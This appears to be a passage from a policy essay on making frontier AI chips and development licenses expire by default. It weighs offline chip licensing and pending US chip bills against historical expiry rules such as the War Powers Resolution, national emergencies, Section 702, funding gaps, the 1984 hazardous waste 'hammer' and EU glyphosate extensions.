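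Reber argued that a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" because it creates a single point of failure. Reber's post lists CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars among the machines that contain Nvidia processors. It compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Reber also cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The government kept a way to decrypt messages, and researchers found serious flaws in the system.

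Some of these objections do not apply to offline licensing. Reber objects to controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent, but a licensing system would be public. Unlike the Clipper Chip, the license gives the regulator no access to the owner's data. A thief who stole the signing key could issue licenses, which keep chips running. To shut chips down, an attacker would have to block new licenses until the old ones ran out, and users might have weeks to notice. Nvidia itself restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its gaming processors in 2021, though that restriction was fixed and could not be imposed remotely.

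The objection about a single point of failure is much stronger. If a cyberattack or a long government shutdown stopped the licensing office from issuing licenses, chips across the country would stop as their allowances ran out. A government could also withhold licenses from a company for political reasons. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global system of this kind would have "significant potential for abuse", and propose reducing it by requiring several major states to approve the rules.

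Regulators could exempt the processor inside a CT scanner, because high-end data center AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, according to O'Gara and colleagues. Exempting chips by type would not protect a hospital whose software runs in a shared data center. Spare licenses would keep that software running through a short outage, but everyone who held them would take longer to halt. Letting chips run approved medical software after a license lapsed would be safer for patients, but somebody would have to build and test that baseline before the first license expired.

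### What exists in 2026 and what Congress would require

Some of the technology is already in commercial products. Intel has sold processors with functions that work only after the customer buys a license, and Nvidia's documentation for the H100 describes firmware checks and rollback protection. Petrie concluded from this that the H100 had the most important security features for offline licensing, though it might not have enough spare memory. Petrie roughly estimated that a working prototype would take three months, a more robust version six months and deployment a year in the best case. The estimate for more secure hardware was two to four years.

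Those estimates date from 2024, and Nvidia has not adopted the idea. In late 2025 it told Reuters that neither it nor any remote actor could disable its processors, as reported in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*. On Petrie's estimate, secure hardware would arrive between late 2028 and late 2030 if work began now. The AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace human research staff before then. AI that writes code could speed up firmware development, but probably not the manufacture and installation of new chips. An expiry rule that has to work in 2027 would therefore need to rely on firmware, with inspections to catch tampering.

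The closest product on the market is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers prove where their chips are. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made it mandatory for cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips, and it already covers more than 100,000 processors (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The US Commerce Department uses the records in its audits. Bloomberg views the changes as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

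The shift does not extend to shutting chips down. Nvidia describes the tool as read-only, unable to change how a processor is set up or operates. According to Converge Digest, the tool can check a chip's identity only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which leaves out the older H100. But a licensing system would need that check too, because a regulator has to know which chip it is licensing.

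Some evidence suggests that customers would accept such controls in return for chips. A reseller with customers in Malaysia told Martin that new export rules were "another hurdle" for honest buyers, but that the firm would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval. Petrie had proposed the same bargain for offline licensing, in which governments would allow sales of licensed chips to customers who could not otherwise buy them.

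The bill closest to this subject is the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop smuggling. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century (Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). One of the others, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licenses for certain other chip sales, which would go ahead if Congress did nothing.

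*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a security mechanism on advanced chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The mechanism, which could be a location signal or periodic inspections, must allow reliable checks on whether someone has diverted the chip illegally. If it cannot confirm that a chip is where it should be, the failure is reported to the Commerce Department. The quoted clauses do not make the chip stop, so the bill is default-on, and a missing chip keeps working until officials act.

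The department would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and could then require them within two more. Rehman notes that the current draft uses "may" for this requirement, where an earlier one used "shall". The mandate in the quoted clauses applies only to chips abroad, so it would not cover the American data centers where US companies do much of their frontier training.

The industry has said different things in public and in private about whether even tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite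 Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Fleet Intelligence makes Foster's account easier to believe, at least for newer chips. It is weaker evidence that offline licensing is feasible, because that requires a meter and a halting mechanism that can withstand tampering by an owner determined to keep the chip running.

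## Whether governments let expiring authority expire

A chip that needs a fresh license stops only if the officials who hold the signing key let its current license expire. Officials have often faced that choice outside AI, because legislatures have put expiry dates on wars, emergency powers, surveillance programs, budgets and entire agencies. In most of these cases, somebody found a way to continue past the date. But a few defaults did close offices and ban industrial practices, and much of the difference comes from how legislators wrote the rules.

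An expiry date also changes what people are willing to agree to before it arrives, and that effect can run in an unexpected direction.

### How the fallback shapes the bargain

In many American school districts, officials propose a budget and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending falls to a level fixed by law. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models this arrangement and assumes that the proposer, called the agenda setter, wants to spend as much as possible. The worse the fallback is for voters, the larger the budget the setter can get approved, because voters who would otherwise face closed schools will accept a budget well above the one they want.

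The same reasoning applies to AI rules. Suppose a legislature must choose how strict to be on a scale from 0 (no restrictions) to 100 (a total halt). The member whose vote decides the outcome prefers 60 and dislikes a rule more the further it is from 60. If the legislature fails to agree, all work halts.

The member wants 60 and the halt is 40 points from that, so the member will accept any offer within 40 points of 60. A proposer who wants lax rules can so offer 20 and win. If failure to agree led to 70 instead, which is only 10 points from 60, the member would reject anything below 50. In general, if the member prefers *v* and the fallback is *r*, the member accepts anything between *r* and 2*v* − *r*, within the limits of the scale.

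| Outcome if nobody agrees | Offers the deciding member accepts | Result with the laxest proposer | Result with the strictest proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no restrictions) | 0 to 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 30 | 30 to 90 | 30 | 90 |
| 60 | 60 only | 60 | 60 |
| 70 | 50 to 70 | 50 | 70 |
| 100 (total halt) | 20 to 100 | 20 | 100 |

When the fallback is a halt, a proposer who wants strict rules can keep the halt in place by making no offer, or one that is sure to fail. Romer and Rosenthal found an equivalent result for budgets. If the fallback already gives the median voter at least as much spending as that voter wants, a proposer who favors spending can do no better than keep the fallback.

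The outcome under a default-off rule depends heavily on who writes the offer, as it does when the fallback is no restrictions at all, so the rule does not by itself favor strictness. Proposers with moderate aims would use less of their power over the outcome. Someone who thinks 40 is right, for example, would offer 40 even though 20 would pass.

A developer applying to renew a license could become the agenda setter. If the developer writes the list of safeguards and the regulator can only accept or refuse it, a regulator that fears a complete shutdown may accept a weak list. This risk is much smaller if the regulator can write the conditions itself.

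Oregon's school budgets provided a test of the theory. Before 1987, districts often had a fallback of zero or close to it. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed them at least the previous year's spending in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that the safety net sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

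Romer and Rosenthal also applied their model to expiry dates. In 1976 Congress was considering a bill to review federal programs from zero at least every five years, which supporters called sunset legislation. Romer and Rosenthal warned that the bill might strengthen the agencies it was supposed to discipline, because committees overloaded with reviews would become lax and no majority would let an important program's budget fall to zero. They recommended a fallback budget above zero for important programs. The nearest equivalent in AI is a license that, when it lapses, returns a company to a cap on research instead of shutting it down.

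The 1978 model allows only one vote. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) lets the setter make a series of proposals, each fitted to the result of the last vote. Under its assumptions, the setter gets her favorite outcome regardless of the starting default. The result depends on policies varying in enough ways for the setter to assemble a different majority each time. It would not hold on the single scale above, because no majority would move away from 60 once the legislature had reached it. But a real AI bill also covers liability, chip exports, state law and spending, so control of the agenda could matter more than the default.

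Both models assume that the fallback will take effect. If the deciding member expects work to continue after the deadline anyway, the true fallback is close to 0, whatever the statute requires. The member then has no reason to accept lax terms to avoid a halt, and developers have no reason to accept strict ones.

### Wars that outlast sixty days

On paper, the War Powers Resolution of 1973 is a default-off rule for wars that Congress has not authorized. The president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities or into a situation where they are clearly imminent. The president must end the operation within 60 days of the report unless Congress approves it, but can take another 30 days by certifying that the troops need the time to withdraw safely.

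President Barack Obama reported the start of air operations in Libya on 21 March 2011, so the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit fell on 20 May. Congress had not approved the operation, but it continued until the end of October. The administration argued that the operation did not amount to "hostilities", although American aircraft were still dropping bombs. Executive Functions' *Trump's Interpretation of the War Powers Resolution Is Wrong But Not Crazy* recounts that Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told Congress that the mission, the danger to American forces, the risk of escalation and the military means were all limited. According to press reports at the time, senior lawyers at the Justice Department and the Pentagon disagreed, and Obama chose the reading that let the operation continue. In June the House of Representatives voted against authorizing the operation and,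 on the same day, against cutting off most of its funding.

The war with Iran was a much harder test because of its size. It began on 28 February 2026, and President Donald Trump reported it on 2 March, so the limit fell on 1 May. On that day Trump told Congress that the hostilities had "terminated", because the two sides had not exchanged fire since a ceasefire on 7 April (Roll Call's *Hostilities with Iran terminated, Trump says in war powers letter* (2026)). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had testified the day before that the clock "pauses or stops in a ceasefire". A group of senators quoted that testimony when they called Trump's statement false and asked for the legal opinion behind it (Office of Senator Kelly's *Letter to OLC* (2026)).

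The senators had a good case. Anderson (2026), in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*, points out that the limit covers imminent hostilities as well as actual fighting. American forces had been blockading Iranian ports since 13 April, and on 19 April they fired on an Iranian ship and seized it. Trump was also threatening to resume the war at any moment.

Earlier presidents had split continuing conflicts in a similar way. During the "Tanker War" of 1987 and 1988, the Reagan administration reported each clash with Iran separately and treated each as closed, which restarted the clock every time. Joe Biden did much the same with air strikes on Iran-backed militias in Iraq and Syria. Anderson notes that earlier administrations generally used this argument only for actions they could plausibly present as separate.

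In June both chambers of Congress voted to direct Trump to end the Iran war, the first time both had done this since the War Powers Resolution became law in 1973 (Zengerle (2026), *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*). Trump complained that the House had acted "right in the middle of my final negotiations" (NPR (2026), *In symbolic vote, Congress directs Trump to remove forces from Iran war*). The measure was a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president for signature, so it probably had no legal force. The 1973 law gave such resolutions the power to end a war, but the Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *INS v. Chadha* cast doubt on that power. The day after its June vote, the Senate rejected a version that would have been binding.

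American forces resumed strikes on 7 July. Trump sent Congress a new notice three days later (Roll Call, *Trump informs Congress of renewed military action against Iran*, 2026). The administration saw it as opening another 60-day window (Zengerle, *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed*, 2026). On 23 July the House voted 214 to 208 to halt the war, and the Senate blocked a similar measure by 49 to 47 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *House votes to limit Trump on Iran*, 2026). The second window would have closed around 8 September, but the war was still going on when the Senate rejected a House-passed resolution on 24 September (Scripps News, *Senate rejects war powers resolution aimed at rebuking Trump over Iran war*, 2026).

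Under the 1973 law, the war's supporters should have needed a majority in each chamber to continue it, and judging by the July votes, they would probably have lost in the House. Because Trump could decide for himself that the clock had stopped, the opponents needed the majorities instead. A binding resolution would also have needed Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote to override a veto.

Anderson explains that courts have dismissed earlier suits over the 60-day limit without deciding whether a president broke it, often because judges thought Congress and the president should settle the matter. Few plaintiffs are legally allowed to sue, though service members sent to fight might qualify.

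The limit still has some effect. Executive Functions notes that Trump claimed to comply with the law instead of declaring it unconstitutional, and that the law let Democrats force repeated votes that became increasingly awkward for some Republicans. Congress went further in 1983, after Ronald Reagan sent Marines to Lebanon. It passed a law, which Reagan signed, declaring that the clock had started and authorizing the mission for 18 months. An expiry date can therefore make a government explain itself and bargain even when it does not stop the activity. For frontier AI, that would be better than silence, but the work would continue during the bargaining.

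### Emergencies renewed by notice

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 makes renewal even easier. A declared emergency, which unlocks special legal powers, ends after a year unless the president publishes a renewal notice and sends it to Congress during the 90 days before the anniversary. The president does not need anyone's agreement and does not have to show that the emergency still exists.

Presidents had declared about 90 emergencies under the act by mid-2025, and roughly half were still in force. The oldest dates from November 1979, when Jimmy Carter froze Iranian government assets during the hostage crisis. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents of both parties have renewed the emergency more than 40 times because sanctions and legal claims have come to depend on it.

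The numbers fit the earlier model of expiring licenses. If officials have a 95% chance of renewing a permission each year, whether or not they should, one that should have ended lasts another 19.5 years on average.

Congress could originally end an emergency by concurrent resolution, and each chamber was supposed to meet every six months to consider doing so. After *Chadha*, Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which a president can veto. It ignored the six-month requirement for four decades. When both chambers voted in 2019 to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell well short of the two-thirds needed to override him. Congress has ended an emergency this way once, in April 2023, when Biden signed a resolution ending the COVID-19 emergency a month before its planned end.

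Before the act passed in 1976, emergencies had no end date, and some had lasted for decades without anyone reviewing them. The yearly notices it requires at least produce a public list. But a license that one official could renew in the same way would restrain an AI company very little, however short its term.

### Surveillance that can outlast its statute

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act expires unless Congress passes a law to renew it. It lets US intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without individual warrants, including messages from Americans who write to those foreigners. Congress created the power in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024, twice after passing a short extension to gain time.

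The law was due to expire again on 20 April 2026. House Republican leaders tried and failed to pass a five-year renewal, then an 18-month one that Trump wanted. Congress then extended the power to 30 April, with the Senate acting by voice vote (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2026). On 30 April, hours before the deadline, the House approved a further extension to 12 June by 261 votes to 111 (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers*, 2026).

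The extensions of 10 and 43 days were a middle course between full renewal and lapse. Members who could not agree on the terms of surveillance could still agree to continue it while they argued. A divided AI regulator would probably find the same compromise attractive, and a company given a series of six-week extensions could finish a large training run without any official having judged it safe.

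Collection continued past both April deadlines because Congress had extended the law, but it could have continued without an extension. A special court approves the program for a year at a time, and each approval remains valid until its own end date even if the statute expires first. In March, the court approved collection until March 2027 (Bloomberg Law's *Secretive Court Backs Extension of Spy Power as Law Lapse Looms* (2026)).

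The Brennan Center, a legal institute that wants stronger privacy protections, used this fact to urge members not to accept a bad renewal out of fear. Its argument closely follows Romer and Rosenthal's reasoning. Because the fallback was mild, the leaders who wrote the renewal bill could not credibly threaten members with the loss of the whole program, and members who wanted changes could hold out longer.

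The mild fallback was not certain, however. Demand Progress, a campaign group, quotes a 2024 letter in which the Justice Department acknowledged that court approvals "would ordinarily provide the legal basis" for making companies cooperate. Around the same time, the press reported that some communications companies had told the government they would stop cooperating if the statute lapsed. A company that doubts its legal position may stop even when officials insist that it can continue. Similarly, a cloud provider could refuse to rent chips to an AI developer whose license had lapsed, even if the developer's lawyers thought it could keep operating.

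Congress does sometimes let a surveillance power expire. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which allowed investigators to demand business records, expired on 15 March 2020 together with two related powers. The House and Senate had each voted for a renewal but never agreed on a text, and Trump threatened a veto. Investigations that had already begun could continue to use the old powers, and the National Security Agency had ended its best-known Section 215 program, the collection of phone records, the year before. Investigators therefore lost little when the powers expired, which probably explains why the lapse lasted.

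### Funding gaps before and after 1980

The Antideficiency Act, a nineteenth-century law, forbids federal agencies to spend money that Congress has not provided. For most of the twentieth century, the law had little effect when Congress was late with a budget. Agencies cut back on travel and hiring but stayed open because they assumed that Congress did not want them to close and would soon fund them.

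Attorney General Benjamin Civiletti ended that practice in April 1980, when he advised President Carter that an agency without funds must shut down and that the Justice Department would enforce the law. The Federal Trade Commission closed for a day the following week. In January 1981 Civiletti issued a second opinion that allowed agencies to continue work needed to protect human life or property.

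The law's text had not changed, but funding gaps became much shorter. The Congressional Research Service, which counts only full days, lists six gaps in the budget years 1977 to 1980. They lasted 8 to 17 days and averaged 11. From late 1981 to 1990 it lists nine gaps, which lasted no more than three days and averaged just under two.

This is the best evidence that a default can speed up a decision once people believe it will take effect. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Congress and its leadership also changed in those years and several of the later gaps fell on weekends. Still, the change was large and came soon after the opinions. Budget disagreements had affected members very little before 1980, but afterwards they closed offices in members' own districts.

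The effect did not last. Funding gaps ran for 21 days from December 1995, 16 days in 2013, 34 days from December 2018 and about six weeks in the autumn of 2025. Party leaders had learned to use the threat of a shutdown to demand things they could not get otherwise, such as money for a border wall in 2018. A halt that hurts both sides shortens a dispute only if neither side expects the other to give in first.

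Exceptions also reduced the pressure to reach an agreement. Airport screeners and air traffic controllers kept working, though without pay until the gap ended. The 2018–19 shutdown affected only part of the government because Congress had already funded much of it for the year. A January 2019 law also promised workers back pay after any future gap. The shutdown ended on the day that absences among air traffic controllers delayed flights into New York's LaGuardia Airport, which suggests that the exceptions had postponed the disruption that was supposed to force an agreement.

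The history matters for AI because a legal opinion can make people obey a default that everyone had ignored, without any new statute, and a later opinion could presumably reverse that. Also, if AI licenses depended on an agency with a yearly budget, a budget fight over an unrelated issue could cause false stops across the industry, unless Congress treated the licensing staff as essential.

### A ban that made the regulator hurry

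Congress wrote a default-off rule for hazardous waste in 1984 because it distrusted the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA's head had resigned the year before in a scandal over toxic waste, and the agency was far behind in writing the rules Congress had ordered. Under an ordinary deadline, companies could have kept burying untreated waste for as long as the agency was late.

The Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984 reversed this. Congress divided hazardous wastes into groups and gave the EPA a deadline for each group, from November 1986 to May 1990, to specify how companies must treat the waste before putting it in the ground. If the agency missed the final deadline for a waste, the law banned disposing of that waste on land. Lawyers call this kind of provision a "hammer".

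The EPA largely kept to the schedule. It issued its first treatment standards the day before the ban on the first group took effect, and it signed the last large set on the final day, 8 May 1990. This was unusual for the agency. In 1985, the Environmental and Energy Study Institute and the Environmental Law Institute found that the EPA had met only about 14% of the deadlines Congress had set for it.

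Companies that produced waste had the most to lose from a missed deadline, so they wanted the EPA to finish its rules on time, which was unusual. The law gave the EPA no general power to extend the deadlines, but it allowed exceptions on specific grounds. If the country lacked enough treatment plants for a particular waste, the EPA could delay the ban for up to two years, and individual companies could apply for shorter extensions. For two of the earlier groups of waste, a missed deadline brought milder restrictions until 1990 instead of a complete ban.

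The same statute contained an expiring license. Owners of existing land disposal sites had been operating under temporary permission while they waited for full permits. The law ended that permission in November 1985 unless the owner had applied for a full permit and certified that the site met the rules on groundwater monitoring and financial responsibility. Roughly two-thirds of about 1,500 sites lost their permission. Because this provision required action from owners and no decision from officials, agency delay could not keep a noncompliant site open or close a compliant one.

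The agency's speed led to flawed rules. In 1992 a federal appeals court struck down parts of the 1990 standards, including rules that let companies dilute some wastes instead of treating them. An agency rushing to avoid a ban may issue a weak standard. For AI, the equivalent would be a safety test that regulators wrote quickly so that licenses could continue.

Some sites also could not comply with the law because no treatment was available. Some laboratories and weapons plants produced waste that was both radioactive and chemically hazardous, and the country had almost nowhere to treat it. The law banned them from burying it untreated and, with few exceptions, from storing it. The default remained in the statute, but in 1991 the EPA announced that it would give a low priority to enforcing the storage ban against sites that kept such waste responsibly.

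### Texas agencies with an end date

Since 1977 Texas has given most of its state agencies an expiry date, usually 12 years ahead. A commission made up mostly of legislators reviews each agency and recommends whether to keep it. The agency then expires unless both chambers pass a bill to continue it and the governor accepts the bill. An expired agency normally gets a year to wind up its affairs.

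Of the agencies it has reviewed, Texas has abolished a little under a tenth outright and about another tenth while moving their work to other agencies. It has continued the rest, usually with changes. These abolition rates overstate how often an agency ended through inaction, because in many cases legislators had decided to abolish it. They are still far higher than the share of national emergencies that Congress has ended.

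When inaction threatened an important agency, someone intervened to save it. In 2017 the Texas legislature finished its regular session without extending several agencies, including the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who presided over the Senate, had held back the bill extending them to force a special session on other matters, including a bill on which bathrooms transgender people could use. In the special session that followed, the legislature quickly extended the agencies but did not pass the bathroom bill. Romer and Rosenthal's model would predict Patrick's attempt to use the agencies as leverage, but not its failure, because legislators were able to vote on the agencies separately from the bathroom bill.

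Two years later, the Texas legislature failed to agree on a bill for the State Board of Plumbing Examiners, so the board and the state's plumbing license law were due to expire. Within about three weeks, Governor Greg Abbott extended the board's life to 2021 by executive order. He relied on emergency powers from Hurricane Harvey, which had struck in 2017, and argued that the recovery required qualified plumbers. A president could probably find similar grounds to extend permission for a training run that the administration considers vital to national security.

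### Who can renew, and who suffers from a lapse

The cases differ most clearly in whether one person can keep the authority going.

| Authority | Who can keep it going | Exceptions | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wars without approval | The president, by deciding that "hostilities" have ended or never began | 30 days for a safe withdrawal | Operations passed the limit in 2011 and 2026. |
| National emergencies | The president, by a yearly notice | None | About half of all emergencies remained in force in 2025. |
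| Section 702 surveillance | Congress and the president | Collection can continue under court approvals | Congress passed repeated extensions. |
| Federal spending | Congress and the president | Work that protects life or property | Agencies closed, at first for short periods. |
| Burial of hazardous waste | The EPA, by issuing treatment standards | Delays for lack of treatment plants, and milder limits for some wastes until 1990 | The EPA mostly met its deadlines. |
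| Texas agencies | The legislature and governor | A year to wind up | About a fifth lost their separate existence. |

Expiry dates have had little force where a president can renew the authority alone. An AI licensing agency whose head could renew a license with a signature would resemble the National Emergencies Act much more than the federal budget, because the president would probably choose that official and might be able to dismiss one who refused. Requiring Congress to renew every license would make the default much stronger, but Congress could not examine several companies every 90 days. The hazardous waste law offers a workable middle course. A statute could let the agency renew a license only by publishing a decision that the developer's evidence met a stated standard, and could forbid extensions granted merely because the agency needed more time.

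A default can still work when it has exceptions. The EPA's power to delay a ban applied to particular wastes, for a stated reason and for a limited time, so companies still expected the ban to take effect. The surveillance exception, by contrast, covers the whole program for as long as the court's approval lasts. An AI law could follow the EPA's narrower approach by allowing a company without a license to serve existing customers or finish safety tests, but not to train a new model. An exception for "national security" would be much harder to limit, because nearly all frontier development could qualify.

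A lapse is also more likely to last when it hurts few people or when those it hurts have no quick way to end it. Section 215 and the minor Texas agencies had few defenders. A halt at a frontier AI company would immediately hurt investors, employees and perhaps millions of customers, while the people it protected would have no visible disaster to point to. Pressure to renew would therefore be intense. Under the hazardous waste law, similar pressure was useful because companies could continue only if the regulator finished its work.

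That solution depended on the EPA being able to name, for most chemical wastes, a treatment that was known to work, such as incineration. AI regulators may have no equivalent, because nobody can yet specify how to make a very capable model safe. An AI regulator facing an automatic ban could therefore end up, as the EPA did with radioactive waste, with a rule that developers cannot meet and strong reasons not to enforce it.

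## Whether a license can lawfully lapse while regulators decide

Presidents and legislatures usually had to act to extend an authority past its expiry date, even if they only published a notice. Many US federal licenses continue without any government action, because a timely-renewal rule keeps a company's old license in force while it waits for a decision, provided it applied on time. An AI statute that didn't address this rule would probably be default-on at every renewal, whatever end dates it set.

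Congress can exempt AI licenses from the rule. Developers would then turn to constitutional arguments, the most serious of which is that a halt caused by regulators' failure to decide censors speech.

### What the timely-renewal rule protects

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how US federal agencies make decisions, covers license renewals in 5 U.S.C. § 558(c). If the holder of a license for a continuing activity applies for renewal on time and completely under the agency's rules, the license "does not expire until the application has been finally determined by the agency" (National Archives, *Administrative Procedure Act*).

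These conditions can be easy to meet. Holders of many nuclear licenses need only apply 30 days before expiry, according to the eCFR's *Effect of timely renewal application*, though power plants have separate provisions. In 2007, the owner of Indian Point, north of New York City, applied to renew the license for one of its reactors. The license reached its end date in September 2013, but the reactor kept running under it until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission renewed it in 2018.

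In *Pan-Atlantic Steamship Corp. v. Atlantic Coast Line* (1957), the Supreme Court let the rule override a limit that Congress had written into another statute. The Interstate Commerce Commission could authorize an urgent shipping service for no more than 180 days in total. It gave Pan-Atlantic this temporary permission in May 1955. When the 180 days ran out, the Commission had not decided on permanent permission, and it let the service continue. Seven railroads sued and lost, by which time the service had run for more than two years. The Court accepted the Commission's point that its proceedings and the court review that followed almost always took longer than 180 days. Three dissenting justices replied that Congress had meant the limit partly to make the Commission hurry, and that the ruling made it meaningless.

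An AI law that merely capped licenses at 90 days would risk the same result. Unlike the shipping law, it would come after the 1946 act, and courts often let a later statute prevail over an earlier one. But under section 559 of title 5, a later statute displaces the act only if it does so expressly. Courts have not insisted on particular words, but a drafter could avoid the risk with one sentence: "Section 558(c) of title 5 does not apply to a license under this Act, which ends on its stated date even if an application for renewal is pending."

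An agency could not by itself make a license lapse while it reviews a renewal application, because its regulations cannot override a statute. It could, however, require companies to apply 120 days before expiry and treat an application without a full safety case as incomplete. A company that filed late or submitted an incomplete application would then lose the rule's protection against lapse.

Section 558(c) might not cover a license for a single training run. The D.C. Circuit's *Miami Mds Company v. Federal Communications Commission* (1994) concerned two companies with permits to build transmitting stations by fixed dates. The commission's staff refused them more time in March and April 1988. Both companies then ordered equipment and finished building within two months. They argued that section 558(c) had kept their permits in force during their appeals inside the agency, which lasted until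 1992. The court disagreed, because building a station is a one-time job that the companies were supposed to finish by the permits' end dates.

Permission for one training run, or for one installment of a run, looks much like permission to build a broadcast station. A general license to develop frontier models looks more like a broadcaster's license, which the holder expects to renew indefinitely. The FCC treats its licenses as continuing unless their wording clearly shows otherwise, under a rule that CustomsMobile reproduces. An AI agency could state on each license that it is not continuing, but a court would decide for itself what the statute covers.

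### Permits that outlive their terms

Water pollution permits show what can happen when expired permits routinely stay in force. The Clean Water Act limits permits to discharge waste into rivers and lakes to five years, so that regulators can tighten them as treatment improves. Under federal rules, an expired permit remains in force if the holder applied for renewal on time. In the late 1990s, roughly a quarter of the largest dischargers were operating on expired permits, and the Environmental Protection Agency set a target of reducing that share to 10%.

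Some permits have lasted far longer than their terms. Merrimack Station, a coal-fired power plant in New Hampshire, had a 1992 permit that expired in 1997, and the agency didn't replace it until 2020. The plant still had to obey the old conditions during those 23 years, but they were written for the technology of 1992. Likewise, an AI company on a continued license would have to maintain only the safeguards that officials had thought adequate for an earlier model.

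### Europe's repeated extensions for pesticides

The European Union's (EU) system for approving pesticides is default-off on paper. A pesticide's active ingredient needs approval, which lasts up to 10 years at first and up to 15 after a renewal. Extensions are not automatic. The European Commission, the EU's executive, may extend an approval only if it will probably expire before a renewal decision "for reasons beyond the control of the applicant".

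The weedkiller glyphosate has nevertheless stayed on the market without a break since its first EU approval. The General Court sets out the sequence of events in *Aurelia Stiftung v European Commission* (2025).

| Date of decision | Decision | New end date |
|---|---|---|
| November 2001 | First approval | 30 June 2012 |
| May 2011 | New list of approved substances | 31 December 2015 |
| 20 October 2015 | Extension | 30 June 2016 |
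| 29 June 2016 | Extension | 31 December 2017 at the latest |
| 12 December 2017 | Renewal | 15 December 2022 |
| 2 December 2022 | Extension | 15 December 2023 |
| 28 November 2023 | Renewal | 15 December 2033 |

Each of the last four decisions on glyphosate came within three weeks of the deadline, and the 2016 decision came a day before it. Extensions are common for other pesticides too. *EU Court severely limits the possibilities for the European Commission to extend*, by PAN Europe, a group that campaigns against pesticides, puts the number at dozens a year. The EU extended its approval of the fungicide dimoxystrobin six times before declining to renew it.

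Three environmental groups challenged the practice, and on 19 November 2025 the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, ruled for all of them. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Plant protection products* (2025), extensions are exceptional, and the Commission may not grant them automatically or systematically. It must work out how long each review needs and extend for that time, rather than grant short extensions and repeat them as needed.

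The Commission must also check whether the applicant helped to cause the delay. In the glyphosate case, it had treated the huge volume of data from the manufacturers as a sign of diligence. The General Court held that an applicant can meet every deadline and still contribute to the delay by submitting inadequate data. This ruling would matter for AI, where a developer could send thousands of pages of test results that do not answer the regulator's main question.

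The ruling came almost three years after the extension it concerned. It annulled only the Commission's refusal to reconsider that extension, so glyphosate's approval until 2033 stands. PAN Europe's *EU Court rulings should lead to better regulation of pesticides* criticises the Commission for continuing to propose extensions afterwards.

On 16 December 2025, four weeks after the rulings, the Commission also proposed removing many of the expiry dates by making approvals indefinite. It presents the change as a way to cut administrative costs and concentrate on the riskiest substances (Ecotox Blog's *European Commission proposes indefinite approval of pesticide active substances* (2026)). The member states prefer to keep end dates for most substances but set them at 15 years for a first approval and 25 for later ones, with unlimited approval for low-risk substances (The Brussels Times' *EU moves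 to tighten pesticide rules while easing burden on producers* (2026)). The European Parliament has postponed its vote until 2027, after 52 scientific and medical bodies warned of risks to health (Boursorama's *Pesticides : le vote sur les autorisations illimitées repoussé à 2027 au Parlement* (2026)). Even when a court can enforce an expiry date against a regulator, the legislature can still repeal it if reviews keep running late.

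### When silence would censor

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a cinema owner had shown a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court struck down the censorship law and held that a censor must, within a short fixed time, either license a film or go to court to stop it. The censor must also prove that the film is not protected speech, and the court must rule promptly.

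*FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990) concerned licenses for adult bookshops and cinemas. Dallas would not issue a license until inspectors had passed the building, and it set no deadline for the inspections, so a business could stay shut because an inspector never came. The Supreme Court held the lack of a deadline unconstitutional. Under the leading opinion, however, the city did not have to start the lawsuit or carry the burden of proof, unlike Maryland's censors.

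A strict AI license would put the burden of action and the burden of proof on the developer, whereas *Freedman* puts both on the government. Even the milder rule in *FW/PBS* lets officials hold up speech only briefly by failing to decide. A lapse is also hard to defend in court because it involves no finding of danger. So it matters a great deal whether any part of AI development counts as speech.

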